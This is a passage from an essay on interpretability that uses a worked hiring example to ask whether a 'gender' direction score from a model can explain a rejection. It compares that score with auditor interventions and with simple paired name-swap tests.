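Someone with access to a model's weights can test all four requirements by trying new inputs, removing directions, repeating the readout late in a conversation and measuring what remains. The person affected by a decision usually can't do any of this. If an employer's model rejects a job applicant and the employer tells her that her score on the "gender" direction was −1, she has to trust that the direction is named correctly, that the score was measured correctly and that it affected the decision.

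Even if all of these are sound, an applicant can't tell from the score alone why she was rejected. Suppose a model accepts applicants when 2q + g is at least 4, where q is the reading for qualifications and g is the reading for gender. Two women both have a gender reading of −1.

| Applicant | q | g | Total | Total with g set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | −1 | 3.2 (rejected) | 4.2 (accepted) |
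| Second | 1 | −1 | 1 (rejected) | 2 (rejected) |

Gender changed the model's decision for the first woman but not for the second, although their scores on the direction are identical. The information in the last column would help them, but getting it requires an intervention on their own cases. An independent auditor with access to the model could do this and report the result in ordinary language, for example that the model would have accepted the first applicant with the gender reading set to neutral.

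Such a report could be valuable but would still be incomplete, because the model might also respond to gender through details that the direction misses. The second woman also couldn't learn from the report which of her qualifications counted against her, whether the model misread her employment history, or what she could change before applying again. Those questions are about facts in her résumé, and a position along a direction in activation space does little to answer them.

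If an applicant only wants to know whether her name affected the decision, a paired test is simpler than analyzing directions. Anyone who can submit applications to the same system can send two that differ only in the name and compare the results, without access to the weights. If the system's answers vary between runs, they would have to repeat the test several times. The test can't show how the model reached its decision, but the applicant can understand the result without knowing what a direction is.
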